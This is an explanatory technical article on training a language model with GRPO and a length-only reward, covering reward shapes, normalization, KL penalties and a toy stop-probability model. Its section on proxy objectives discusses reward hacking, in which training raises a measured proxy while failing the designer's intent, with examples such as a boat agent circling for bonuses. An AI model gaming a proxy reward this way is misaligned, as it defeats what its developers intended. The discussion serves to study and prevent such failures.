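# Steering the output length of a language model with a token-count reward: what the experiments show about proxy objectives

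## Background: how a language model writes, stops and learns from reward

In *Reinforcement learning for reasoning* (June 2025), the software company Weights & Biases trained two copies of one small language model on the same data for the same number of steps. The reward favored outputs of 500 tokens for one copy and 100 tokens for the other. After training, the first copy averaged 503 tokens per output and the second averaged 75.

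A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes, often a short word or part of one. Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring what it produces. Developers mostly use it with rewards for something they care about, such as human approval or a correct answer in mathematics. The reward in both runs depended only on how the number of tokens compared with a target, not on whether the text was true, relevant or even grammatical. Such a reward takes almost no compute, and anyone can check the result by counting. Because it leaves out nearly everything that makes a text worth reading, it is also a convenient small example of a much larger concern about what happens when training optimizes a measurement that only stands in for what the designer wants.

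### Tokens, the stop token and the cap

The model in the tutorial belongs to Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen's *Key Concepts* puts the family's vocabulary at 151,646 tokens and shows how the word "tokenization" splits into "token" and "ization". One token covers roughly three or four characters of English, so 500 tokens are about 1,500 to 2,000 characters, or a few paragraphs, and 100 tokens are a few sentences.

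The model writes one token at a time. At each step, it uses the prompt and the text written so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A program picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The program can pick the most probable token every time (greedy decoding) or draw one at random according to the probabilities (sampling). Greedy decoding always gives the same output for the same prompt, and Hugging Face's guide *Generation with LLMs* includes an example in which it gets stuck repeating "I am a cat". The training described here needs sampling because it compares different outputs for the same prompt.

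Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole output. For a prompt $x$ and an output $y$ made of tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$,

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable weights. In reinforcement learning the name for this distribution over outputs is the policy. "The policy" and "the model" refer to the same object; the first term just draws attention to the probabilities.

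The vocabulary includes a stop token, which ends the output when the program draws it. For Qwen's chat models, it is the marker that closes a turn of conversation. Like any other token, the stop token has some probability at every step. If the program never draws it, generation continues to a maximum length set by the user, called the cap. An output that ends at the cap is truncated and may well break off mid-sentence. The version of Hugging Face's library that the guide describes has a default cap of 20 tokens, while Qwen gives 38,912 tokens as the maximum message length for its Qwen3 models in "thinking" mode.

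An output's length $L = \min(T, C)$ is therefore the step $T$ at which the program draws the stop token, or the cap $C$ if it never draws one. The procedure has no setting for a target length, so training can change length only by changing the same token probabilities that determine everything else about the text.

### Learning from a score

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's textbook on this stage of training, describes a simple loop. The policy generates outputs for a batch of prompts, a scorer rates them, and an optimizer adjusts the weights so that high-scoring outputs become more probable. The loop then repeats with fresh outputs from the adjusted policy. The scorer may be a second model that has learned to predict human preferences, a program that checks whether a mathematical answer is right, or a single line of code that counts tokens.

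That any of these will do follows from the mathematics. The quantity to maximize is the expected reward, $J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(x, y)$. Its gradient, the direction in which to move the weights, involves only the gradient of the policy, and since $\nabla \pi = \pi \, \nabla \log \pi$, it takes the form

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[ R(x, y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \right].$$

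The second factor is the direction that makes the output $y$ more probable. The reward is a number that multiplies it. A positive reward raises the output's probability and a negative one lowers it, with a larger change when the reward is further from zero. The update uses only the reward's value, so the reward doesn't have to be differentiable and can come from any source.

However, training on raw rewards is noisy. Suppose the reward is minus the distance from a target length. Every reward is then zero or negative, so training never directly raises the probability of any output, and good outputs become more likely only because the probability of bad ones is pushed down more. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline, an estimate of the typical reward for that prompt. Lambert shows that this reduces the gradient's variance without changing its expected value. The difference between the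 reward and the baseline is called the advantage, and it measures how much better an output did than expected.

### One step of GRPO

Algorithms differ mainly in how they get the baseline. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), long the standard choice, trains a second network to predict it, often about as large as the model itself. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced for training on mathematics problems, does without the second network. It samples several outputs for the same prompt, a group, and uses the group's own average. With rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$ for the $G$ outputs in a group, the advantage of output $i$ is

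$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)},$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards in the group spread. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 and a cap of 1,024 tokens. A group of four is enough to see the arithmetic. In this made-up example the target is 100 tokens and the reward is minus the distance from it. The mean reward is −50 and the standard deviation about 36.

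| Length of output | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | +50 | +1.39 |
| 140 | −40 | +10 | +0.28 |
| 160 | −60 | −10 | −0.28 |
| 200 | −100 | −50 | −1.39 |

The output of 140 tokens misses the target by 40 but still has the highest advantage, because the others in its group missed by more. Had the four lengths been 300, 320, 350 and 400, the output of 300 tokens would have had the highest advantage. Training therefore moves the output length towards the target from any starting point, as long as the rewards within a group differ. If they are all equal, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. With a length reward this happens, for example, when all the outputs reach the cap.

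The update then gives each token the advantage of the output it belongs to. The optimizer raises the probability of every token in the 100-token output, including the stop token at its end, and lowers the probability of every token in the 200-token output. Most words in the 100-token output had nothing to do with its length, but they receive the same advantage as the stop token. Over many groups, the accidental changes in probability should largely cancel, leaving those that favor whatever regularly occurs with higher reward.

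The original GRPO formula can change output length even when the reward has no length term. It averages over the tokens of each output before averaging over the group, so each token's push is divided by the output's length. Interconnects' *Recent reasoning research*, a post on Lambert's newsletter, compares two correct answers with the same advantage, one of 10 tokens and one of 1,000. Each token of the short answer gets a far larger push. Among wrong answers, each token of a long answer is discouraged less than each token of a short one. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the documentation of a widely used implementation, describes a different default, which divides by the total number of tokens across the group, and a variant that divides by a constant. An experimenter therefore needs to know which formula was used before attributing a change in length to the reward.

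Otherwise, the choice of GRPO matters little. Interconnects stresses that GRPO is closely related to PPO and several older methods, and that decisions about data and batching often matter more than the differences between these algorithms.

### The KL penalty

The procedure so far has no term to keep the policy near its starting point. If strange text earned a higher reward than ordinary text, training would move towards strange text. The usual brake is a comparison with the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before training. Lambert writes the objective in his lecture slides as the expected reward minus a charge for drift:

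$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}[R(x, y)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

$D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(\pi / \pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own outputs. It is zero when the two distributions agree and grows when the policy often produces text that the reference model would almost never produce. The whole second term is the KL penalty, and β sets its strength.

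GRPO estimates the divergence token by token. If $u$ is the reference model's probability for a token divided by the policy's, the estimate is $u - \log u - 1$. For example, if the reference model would stop at some point in a text with probability 0.01 and the trained policy stops there with probability 0.5, then $u$ is 0.02 and the estimate is about 2.9. At β = 0.04, the value in *DeepSeekMath*, the penalty for that token is about 0.12. This is small compared with an advantage of 1.39, so a model can still learn to stop at new points.

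Many current runs have no KL penalty. Hugging Face sets the penalty's coefficient, β, to zero by default, citing several studies that found the term unnecessary for GRPO, and Lambert observes that many reasoning projects have switched it off. Those projects typically reward verified answers, and some start from a base model that must change a lot during training. Interconnects suggests that the penalty could still help when training starts from a model that already follows instructions, as it did in the Weights & Biases tutorial.

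### Proxy and intended objectives

The argument for such a brake is that the proxy objective, which the reward measures, can differ from the intended objective, which is what the designer wants. Reward hacking means raising the proxy objective in a way that fails or harms the intended one. In a standard example, an agent steering a boat in a racing game learned to circle and collect bonus items instead of following the course.

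Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. Two reward functions form a hackable pair if they rank at least one pair of policies in opposite order. In their example, a robot should clean three rooms of equal value but earns reward only for the attic. The proxy reward ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, and the true reward ranks them the other way round. Skalse and colleagues prove that over the set of all policies, essentially the only pairs that are not hackable are those in which both rewards rank all policies in the same order and those in which one reward is constant. A length-only reward forms a hackable pair with a true reward that values quality, because with a target of 500 tokens it ranks 500 tokens of gibberish above a good answer of 300.

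A proxy can easily count as hackable in this sense, whether or not training would actually end up at the gibberish. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) instead defines reward hacking by its outcome. It defines a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true one on the behavior of some base policy, such as the model before training. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing that proxy leaves the true reward lower than the base policy's. In one experiment on language models, a small reward model served as the proxy and a larger one stood in for the true reward. The base policy scored 16.37 on the larger model. Training on the proxy alone lowered this score to 9.16, while training with a well-chosen KL penalty raised it slightly, to 16.81.

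Under Laidlaw and colleagues' first condition, a token count is a proxy for quality only if outputs nearer the target length already tended to be better before training. They consider a "proxy" that is the true reward with its sign flipped. Optimizing it does harm, but they would hesitate to call that reward hacking, because nobody had reason to take it for a proxy. If the designer wants only a certain length, the proxy and the intended objective are the same, so there is nothing to hack. The tutorial is close to that case.

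### Why anyone rewards length

The most common reason to control output length is to save computation, since every token requires some. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) describe how ordinary reinforcement learning tends to lengthen outputs without improving quality to match, partly because reward models trained on human preferences favor wordy answers and partly because models that reason at length do so inefficiently. After standard GRPO training, one of their models averaged 12,885 tokens per problem on a 2024 mathematics competition. With their length term in the reward, it averaged 8,760 tokens and scored slightly higher.

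Other developers want a model that can match a length the user requests. The L1 method, which Interconnects describes as the first study of controlling output length through reinforcement learning, adds a term to the reward based on how far the output's length is from the requested target.

Some people want longer outputs, because a model that writes more intermediate reasoning can solve harder problems. Wolfe notes in *GRPO++* that outputs commonly grow during training on reasoning tasks as the model learns to use more computation on difficult questions. A reward for correct answers alone can produce that growth, so the case for rewarding length directly is weaker on these tasks than the case for penalizing it.

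The last reason to reward length is that it is about the simplest test of a training program, since it needs no human judges or answer key. This is why an exercise in Hugging Face's *LLM Course documentation* introduces GRPO with a reward for outputs of 50 tokens. If the average length doesn't move towards 50, the program has a bug or a bad setting, and the student can find that out without reading any outputs.

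## Writing the length reward: unit, sign, shape and scale

A length-only reward fits on one line of code, but writing it requires choosing a unit, a sign, a shape and a scale. Official tutorials have contained mistakes in both the unit and the sign. The shape and scale affect how training behaves when the model starts far from the target, although GRPO's normalization cancels part of their effect.

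### Unit

The program can count characters, words or tokens. A character count needs only the text and means the same for every model. People usually ask for a length in words, as in "a summary of 100 words", but somebody has to define a word. Splitting the text at spaces works for English but would count a whole Chinese paragraph as one word, and a model can learn to exploit a careless word count. At each token, the model either stops or continues. Tokens also determine the cost of an output, and the cap is counted in tokens. But vocabularies differ, so 100 tokens from one model may hold more text than 100 from another. Tokens are the natural unit for an experiment on when a single model stops.

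Hugging Face shows the difference between counting characters and counting tokens with two outputs, " blue." and " in the sky.", each with a leading space. A character-count reward returns 6 and 12 for them, and a token-count reward returns 2 and 4.

In the Hugging Face course's *Practical Exercise*, mlabonne says the reward encourages text 50 tokens long, but the code measures each output with Python's len(), which counts characters. Fifty characters are about 13 to 17 tokens, or one short sentence. The exercise still runs, and the reward climbs towards zero, which mlabonne presents as a good sign. But the trainer logs the output length separately, in tokens, so a student who checks that log after a successful run would find a length far below 50 and might look for the bug in the training settings. The same mismatch appears on another page of the course, Hugging Face's *Implementing GRPO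 in TRL*, with a target of 20.

This mistake is easy to make because the library version that the exercise installs passes only the text of the outputs to the reward function, so counting tokens means running the tokenizer again. Later versions also pass the token IDs, so the correct count takes no more code than the wrong one. The count can also go wrong when the prompts are chat messages, because the library then passes each output as a list containing one message, and len() returns 1 for every output. All the rewards in a group are then equal, so the model learns nothing.

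The toy rewards that Oumi (2025) includes in a training library have "token" in their names but count words, because they split the text at whitespace. Testing a reward function on two or three strings of known length catches any of these errors before training starts.

### Sign

A code comment in an early quick-start example from Hugging Face said that the reward function favored outputs close to 20 characters. However, the function returned $|20 - L|$, where $L$ is the length in characters, instead of $-|20 - L|$. An output of exactly 20 characters therefore earned 0, the lowest possible reward, and an output of 220 characters earned 200.

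A user on Hugging Face's forum asked about the reward in *Help understanding GRPO quick start in docs*, pointing out that it grows without bound as outputs get longer. Another user had already reported this to the developers. The README for the library, *TRL*, contained the same line. By April 2025 Hugging Face had added the missing minus sign to the documentation.

For outputs longer than 20 characters, $|20 - L|$ equals $L - 20$, so the faulty example rewarded longer outputs and would push the model towards the cap. In a group where every output was shorter than 20 characters, the shortest would get the highest reward.

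A positive average reward means that the sign is wrong, because minus a distance can never be positive. The mistake can't be detected from whether the reward curve rises, because training raises the reward with either sign.

### Shape

After choosing the unit and sign, we still have to choose the reward's shape. Many functions peak at the target, and some useful length rewards have no target. In the table, $T$ is the target and $C$ is the cap.

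| Reward | Formula | Far from the target |
|---|---|---|
| Raw length | $L$ | No target; the longer output always wins, up to the cap |
| Absolute deviation | $-\lvert L - T\rvert$ | Every further token costs 1 |
| Squared deviation | $-(L - T)^2$ | Every further token costs more than the one before |
| Permitted range from $a$ to $b$ | $-\max(0,\ a - L,\ L - b)$ | 0 inside the range; every token outside it costs 1 |
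| Bounded deviation | $\max(0,\ 1 - \lvert L - T\rvert / T)$ | Flat at 0 from twice the target upwards |
| Smooth curve | $(L/T)\, e^{1 - L/T}$ | Approaches 0 ever more slowly |
| Soft penalty in the last $W$ tokens before the cap | $-\min(1,\ \max(0,\ (L - C + W)/W))$ | No target; 0 until the window begins, then falls to −1 |

Raw length suits someone who only wants to see whether training has any effect. Its negative, $-L$, has its maximum at an empty output.

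Absolute deviation is the usual choice for a target. Oumi calls it the "sharp" reward and offers the smooth curve as the "soft" one. The main argument for squaring the deviation is that it penalizes rare large misses more than frequent small ones. A policy that always misses by 50 tokens has the same average absolute deviation, 50, as one that hits the target three times out of four and misses by 200 the fourth time. Their average squared deviations are 2,500 and 10,000, respectively. Someone who wants dependable lengths would prefer the first policy, which squared deviation penalizes less.

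A permitted range suits a designer who doesn't care about differences of a few tokens. It also keeps GRPO's normalization from magnifying those differences. Suppose the target is 100 and a group has lengths of 99, 100, 101 and 102. The absolute deviations are at most two tokens, but dividing by their small standard deviation gives advantages of 0, 1.41, 0 and −1.41. The optimizer would push as hard over two tokens as it did over a hundred in the previous section's table. With a permitted range from 90 to 110, all four rewards are zero, so the group produces no push.

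Several recent projects combine such ranges with rewards for content. *LongWriter-Zero* (2025), which targets very long texts, sets a separate range for each request. The reward is 1 for an output inside the range and the output's length divided by the lower bound for a shorter one. Above the range, the reward falls linearly with length. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) defines the range as a ratio to the length of a real reply, penalizes outputs that are too short more heavily, and caps the total penalty. In *How2Everything* (2026), which trains models to write how-to instructions, the reward decays exponentially outside the range. A Qwen model with 8 billion parameters averaged 149 tokens without this term and 97 with it, the same as the reference texts.

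Bounded rewards are easier to combine with other terms because one very long output cannot produce an enormous number. However, they provide little or no training signal far from the target. If the target is 100 tokens and the untrained model writes 300 to 400, the bounded deviation is zero for every output and training never begins. Absolute deviation would work well from the same starting point. The smooth curve avoids this flat region in principle, but at ten times the target its value is about 0.001, and the differences between outputs are even smaller.

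The soft penalty near the cap has a different purpose. *DAPO* (2025), a report on a large training system for mathematical reasoning, introduced it to reduce noise in training. The usual practice of giving every truncated output a bad reward adds noise because it also punishes sound reasoning that ran out of room. The soft penalty begins some way before the cap and grows gradually. In an example from Hugging Face's *Reward Functions*, the cap is 100 tokens, the window is 20, and an output of 90 tokens receives a reward of −0.5. The penalty is zero below 80 tokens, so it doesn't affect the length of ordinary outputs.

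### Scale

GRPO normalizes rewards within each group, which changes the effect of each reward shape. Take a group of four outputs with 60, 90, 150 and 300 tokens and a target of 100. If the reward is the negative absolute deviation from the target, the outputs receive −40, −10, −50 and −200, with a mean of −75 and a standard deviation of 73.7. The reward for the 90-token output is 65 above the mean, so its advantage is 65 / 73.7, or 0.88. For the other shapes, the permitted range is 80 to 120 tokens, and the soft penalty has a cap of 320 tokens and a window of 40. The same calculation gives the following advantages for these shapes.

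| Reward | 60 tokens | 90 tokens | 150 tokens | 300 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute deviation | +0.48 | +0.88 | +0.34 | −1.70 |
| Squared deviation | +0.56 | +0.65 | +0.51 | −1.73 |
| Permitted range | +0.52 | +0.80 | +0.38 | −1.71 |
| Bounded deviation | +0.31 | +1.23 | 0.00 | −1.54 |
| Smooth curve | +0.40 | +0.84 | +0.47 | −1.71 |
| Soft penalty near the cap | +0.58 | +0.58 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
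| Raw length | −0.97 | −0.65 | 0.00 | +1.62 |

Squaring changes the reward of the 300-token output from −200 to −40,000, but its advantage barely moves, because no advantage in a group of four can be further from zero than $\sqrt{3}$, about 1.73. The gap in advantage between the 90-token and 150-token outputs shrinks from 0.54 to 0.14, because the single large miss now accounts for nearly all of the standard deviation. The resulting advantages are close to those of the soft penalty near the cap, which has no target. As long as groups contain one very long output, squared deviation mostly trains the model to avoid very long outputs and gives little guidance towards 100 tokens. Bounded deviation, by contrast, separates the outputs near the target most clearly.

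The smooth curve gives a 150-token output a higher advantage than a 60-token one, although 60 is nearer to the target, because the curve falls faster below the target than above it.

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number has no effect. If each reward $r$ becomes $ar + b$ with $a > 0$, the mean becomes $a \cdot \text{mean}(r) + b$ and the standard deviation becomes $a \cdot \text{std}(r)$, so

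$$\frac{(ar_i + b) - (a \cdot \text{mean}(r) + b)}{a \cdot \text{std}(r)} = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

Dividing the rewards in the example by 1,000 gives −0.04, −0.01, −0.05 and −0.2, with a mean of −0.075 and a standard deviation of 0.0737. The advantages are still 0.48, 0.88, 0.34 and −1.70, so a missing factor of 1,000 goes unnoticed. (Many programs add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, which makes a difference only when the rewards are extremely small.) A negative $a$ reverses every advantage, so a missing minus sign ruins a run.

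Scale does matter when the experimenter switches off the normalization, as Hugging Face's trainer allows. According to its documentation, the size of the updates then depends on the raw rewards. Common optimizers compensate for much of a constant factor by rescaling the gradient, but they can't restore the balance between the reward and a KL penalty. In the earlier example, the penalty was about 0.12 at a token where the model had learned to stop. That is negligible next to 65, the unnormalized advantage of the 90-token output. Dividing the reward by 1,000 reduces the advantage to 0.065, which is smaller than the penalty. It has the same effect on this balance as multiplying β by 1,000.

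Scale also matters when the reward has a second term, even with normalization, because the trainer adds the terms before normalizing the sum. Suppose the designer adds one point for a numbered list, and only the 150-token output contains one. If the length term is the absolute deviation in tokens, the point counts as much as one token of deviation, and the output's advantage rises from 0.34 to 0.35. If the designer first divides the length term by 1,000, the same point raises the advantage to 1.71, the highest in the group, and differences in length hardly affect the advantages.

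*LongWriter-Zero* normalizes each part of its mixed reward before combining them, so that length cannot outweigh writing quality. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains models to write database queries, adds the soft penalty to six other terms. The penalty starts from zero at 6,000 tokens and reaches its limit of −0.5 at 8,000. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) adapts the same penalty to agents with varying budgets and must rescale it. In *DAPO*, the task reward is −1 or +1, a spread of 2, and the penalty goes down to −1. The agents' task reward is 0 or 1, so the penalty must be halved to keep the same weight.

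### Lengths requested in the prompt

A fixed target teaches the model one length for every prompt. If the target instead comes from the prompt, the same formulas can teach the model to produce the length requested. Jie, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *Prompt-Based Length Controlled Generation with Reinforcement Learning*, did this for news summaries with four kinds of instruction: equal to, more than, less than, or between given numbers of tokens. "Equal to" uses absolute deviation and "between" uses a permitted range. "More than" and "less than" use ranges with one open end, so an empty summary would earn the full reward for "less than 100 tokens". To maintain the quality of the summaries, they also trained the model to imitate human-written ones.

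Users phrase such requests in many ways, so Jie and colleagues trained a small separate model to extract the numbers. It made no errors in their tests, even on phrasings it had not seen in training. They also compared the formula with two models trained to predict its value. Such a learned reward can only add error when a program can count the property exactly. Before reinforcement learning, the summaries missed the requested length by 11.9 tokens on average. Training with the formula reduced this to 7.4, while training with the two models reduced it only to 9.3 and 9.1.

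The benefit depended heavily on the kind of instruction. For the smallest model on one set of articles, the average miss fell from 41.9 tokens to 13.8 for "more than" instructions, but only from 0.5 to 0.4 for "less than" instructions. The human-written summaries averaged 71 tokens and the requested lengths about 100, so a model that had learned to imitate the summaries already satisfied most "less than" requests.

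Later work has used requested lengths in other settings. *Med-U1* (2025), for instance, offers a target-length reward as an option in training for medical questions. *LARFT* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses the bounded deviation, measured in words, for requests of 10 to 4,000 words. Because the deviation is divided by the target, a miss of 50 words on a request for 100 is penalised as much as a miss of 500 on a request for 1,000. In standard GRPO this division matters less than it seems to, because all outputs in a group share one prompt and one target, so the common factor cancels. The lower limit of zero has a larger effect. For a request of 10 words, every output of 20 words or more gets zero reward, so the model learns nothing from a group of four such outputs.

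Even so, the plain reward worked. Zhang and colleagues used it to train four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, then tested them on LIFEBench, a set of length-following tasks. The deviation score fell for all four, from 38.8 to 30.7 for the model that improved least and from 44.7 to 22.3 for the one that improved most. Their full method adds a second exercise, in which the model is given its own outputs and learns to state how many words they contain. This lowered the two models' scores further, to 20.0 and 18.0. The counting exercise helped only in combination with the length reward, and on its own it left the ability to follow length requests almost unchanged.

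## How a length reward changes when the model stops

A toy model with one adjustable number shows why a length reward changes output length so easily. It also predicts what else should change, although real language models differ from it in several ways.

### A model with one stop probability

Suppose a model stops with the same probability $h$ at every token, regardless of the prompt and what it has already written. To produce an output of $n$ tokens, counting the stop token, it must continue $n-1$ times and then stop, which has probability $(1-h)^{n-1}h$. The mean length is $\mu = 1/h$, so a stop probability of 1% gives 100 tokens on average and 0.2% gives 500.

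A neural network computes a score for each token, the logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. If the only choices are stopping and continuing, the stop probability is $h = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, where $z$ is the stop logit, and the mean length is $1 + e^{-z}$. Lowering the logit by 0.7 roughly doubles the mean, and lowering it by 1.6 raises the mean from 100 tokens to 500.

The policy gradient multiplies each output's reward by the direction that makes the output more probable. The log-probability of an output of length $L$ is $(L-1)\log(1-h) + \log h$. Its derivative with respect to $z$ has a contribution of $-h$ from every token at which the model continued and $1-h$ from the stop:

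$$\frac{d \log P(L)}{dz} = (1-h) - (L-1)h = 1 - \frac{L}{\mu}.$$

Multiplying by the reward and averaging gives

$$\frac{dJ}{dz} = \mathbb{E}\left[R\left(1 - \frac{L}{\mu}\right)\right] = -\frac{\text{Cov}(R, L)}{\mu}.$$

When longer outputs tend to get higher rewards, the covariance between reward and length is positive. The gradient with respect to the stop logit is then negative, so training lowers the logit and outputs get longer. When shorter outputs tend to get higher rewards, training raises the logit. Subtracting a constant baseline from the reward doesn't change this, because a constant has no covariance with length.

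In the first worked example, the group has lengths of 100, 140, 160 and 200 tokens and a target of 100. The covariance between advantage and length is −36. Dividing by the group's mean length of 150 and reversing the sign gives +0.24, so the stop logit rises. A choice unrelated to length, such as "big" or "large", has no covariance with the reward, so its expected gradient is zero. Although the optimizer adjusts the probability of every token, the expected effect of a length reward is therefore almost entirely on the stop probability.

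The toy model is bad at hitting a target length, however. The standard deviation of its lengths is about equal to their mean. If the reward is minus the absolute deviation from 100 tokens, the mean length that maximizes it is only about 60 tokens, and outputs still miss the target by about 63 tokens on average. The trained news summarizer in the previous section came much closer to its requested lengths. To be that accurate, a model has to make its stop probability depend on how much it has written.

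### When the signal disappears

The covariance is zero if all outputs in a group have the same length. This can mean the model has succeeded, since a model that always writes exactly 100 tokens has nothing left to learn from a target of 100. It can also mean that every output reached the cap.

In the toy model, with a cap of 1,000 tokens and a per-token stop probability of 0.01%, each output reaches the cap about 90% of the time, and all eight outputs in a group are truncated 45% of the time. With a stop probability of 0.001%, this happens in 92% of groups. A reward for short outputs therefore works most slowly on the models that are least likely to stop.

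Hugging Face's trainer logs the share of outputs that were truncated and the share whose group all received the same reward. If both are high, the length cap is probably why the rewards are equal. If only the second is high, the model may have reached its target length, or the reward may be the same across the lengths the model is producing. The average output length distinguishes these two cases.

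A group of outputs that gives no reward signal can still change the model if the loss includes a KL penalty. In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) ran GRPO on problems that the model could not solve. The reward and the policy loss stayed at zero, but the shortest outputs became much shorter. They attribute this drop in length to the KL term.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

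The gradient gives a direction of change but not where training should end. With a KL penalty, the end point has an exact formula. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, give the best policy as

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. The policy keeps the reference model's probabilities but multiplies each by a factor that grows with the reward. A small β makes the factor steep.

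The proof takes a few lines, which *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) writes out in full. Putting the reward and the penalty under one logarithm gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[R] - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta\, \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{R/\beta}}{\pi}\right] = \beta \log Z - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the policy. The divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ alone maximizes the objective. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that the formula is the same for rewards from human preferences and rewards from a checking program. It also holds for a token count.

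Without a KL penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the outputs with the highest reward. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and stress that it would happen even with a perfect reward. If the reward depends only on length and the target is 100 tokens, a policy that writes good 100-token answers scores no higher than one that always repeats the same word for 100 tokens. If the text stays sensible in a run without the penalty, the reason must be the path that training takes and when it stops.

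#### The content at a given length

If the reward depends only on length, the factor $e^{R/\beta}$ is the same for any two outputs of equal length. For two such outputs $y$ and $y'$,

$$\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi^*(y' \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)}.$$

The best policy changes how often each length occurs, but not the relative frequencies of outputs of the same length. If 5% of the reference model's 500-token answers to a question contain a false claim, 5% of the best policy's 500-token answers do too.

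Average quality may still change. A model that normally answers "What is the capital of France?" in one sentence may reach 500 tokens only when it rambles or repeats itself, and a target of 500 would make those outputs common. The prediction also applies to each prompt separately. Before training, most 500-token outputs might be essays, and afterwards they might include answers to arithmetic questions, so a comparison that pools all prompts could find a large change even if the prediction were exactly right. The sections on quality and side effects cover the tests.

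#### The cost of changing the mean length

How far must the policy move from the reference model to change its mean length? In the toy model, the KL divergence between stopping with probability $h'$ and stopping with probability $h$ is

$$D_{\text{KL}} = \left(\frac{1}{h'} - 1\right)\log\frac{1-h'}{1-h} + \log\frac{h'}{h} \approx k - 1 - \ln k,$$

where $k$ is the factor by which the mean grows. The approximation holds when both stop probabilities are small.

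| Change in mean length | $k$ | Divergence in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Cut to a fifth | 0.2 | 0.81 |
| Halved | 0.5 | 0.19 |
| Doubled | 2 | 0.31 |
| Five times as long | 5 | 2.39 |

A nat is the unit of divergence when it is calculated with natural logarithms. Turning one fair yes-or-no choice into a certainty adds 0.69 nats of divergence, and doubling the mean length adds less than half that. Making one such choice certain in each of 25 sentences would add about 17 nats. At β = 0.04, the penalty for a fivefold rise in length is about 0.1 reward units.

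*A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (2020) proves that, among distributions with a required average, the one closest to a given model is an exponential reweighting of it. Reweighting the toy model's lengths this way gives another constant stop probability, so the table shows the smallest change to the model that can raise its mean length to each value.

Setting an exact length requires a larger KL divergence from the reference model than changing the mean. Starting from a mean of 100 tokens, raising the mean to 500 requires 2.4 nats, while making every output exactly 500 tokens long requires 9.6. The required divergence also depends on how much the reference model's lengths vary for each prompt, and is smaller when they vary more. If they follow a bell curve around 100 tokens with a standard deviation of 20, moving the mean to 200 requires 12.5 nats, forty times the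 toy model's 0.31.

#### Raw length has no natural stopping point

When the reward is simply $L$, the same formula shows that raising the mean from $\mu$ to $k\mu$ adds $(k-1)\mu$ to the reward and $\beta(k - 1 - \ln k)$ to the penalty. For large $k$, raising the mean by another $\mu$ adds $\mu$ to the reward and at most $\beta$ to the penalty. If $\beta$ is smaller than about $\mu$, a longer mean is always better, so there is no finite optimum. If $\beta$ is larger, the best mean is $\beta\mu/(\beta-\mu)$. With an original mean of 100 tokens, that is 200 tokens for $\beta = 200$ and 1,100 for $\beta = 110$. Typical values of $\beta$ are far below one, so the cap determines the length. The section after next describes runs that collapse there.

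GRPO's normalization weakens this conclusion. In the toy model, the standard deviation of the lengths grows with their mean, so dividing by it keeps the push towards longer outputs constant, while the KL penalty's push back towards shorter ones grows. The two balance when the mean is $1 + 1/\beta$ times its original value. For β = 0.04 that is 26 times, so a mean that starts at 100 tokens would reach 2,600, which is finite but well above the cap of 1,024 in *DeepSeekMath*.

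### Where real models depart from the toy

In the toy model, the expected number of remaining tokens is always $1/h$, even after 400 tokens. In real text, it depends on what has been written so far. For example, a proof is probably nearly over once it has reached "therefore", but probably not if it has just reached "wait".

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Value Model*, measured this by training a model to predict, at every token, how much more text would follow. They assigned each token before the stop a constant cost of $1-\gamma$ and discounted future costs by $\gamma$ per token. With $\ell$ tokens remaining, the total is

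$$G = -(1 - \gamma^{\ell}).$$

This value always lies between −1 and 0. With $\gamma = 0.997$, the setting used for one family of models, it is −0.26 when 100 tokens remain and −0.78 when 500 remain. A program can count the tokens that remain at each position, so every sampled output supplies its own training data.

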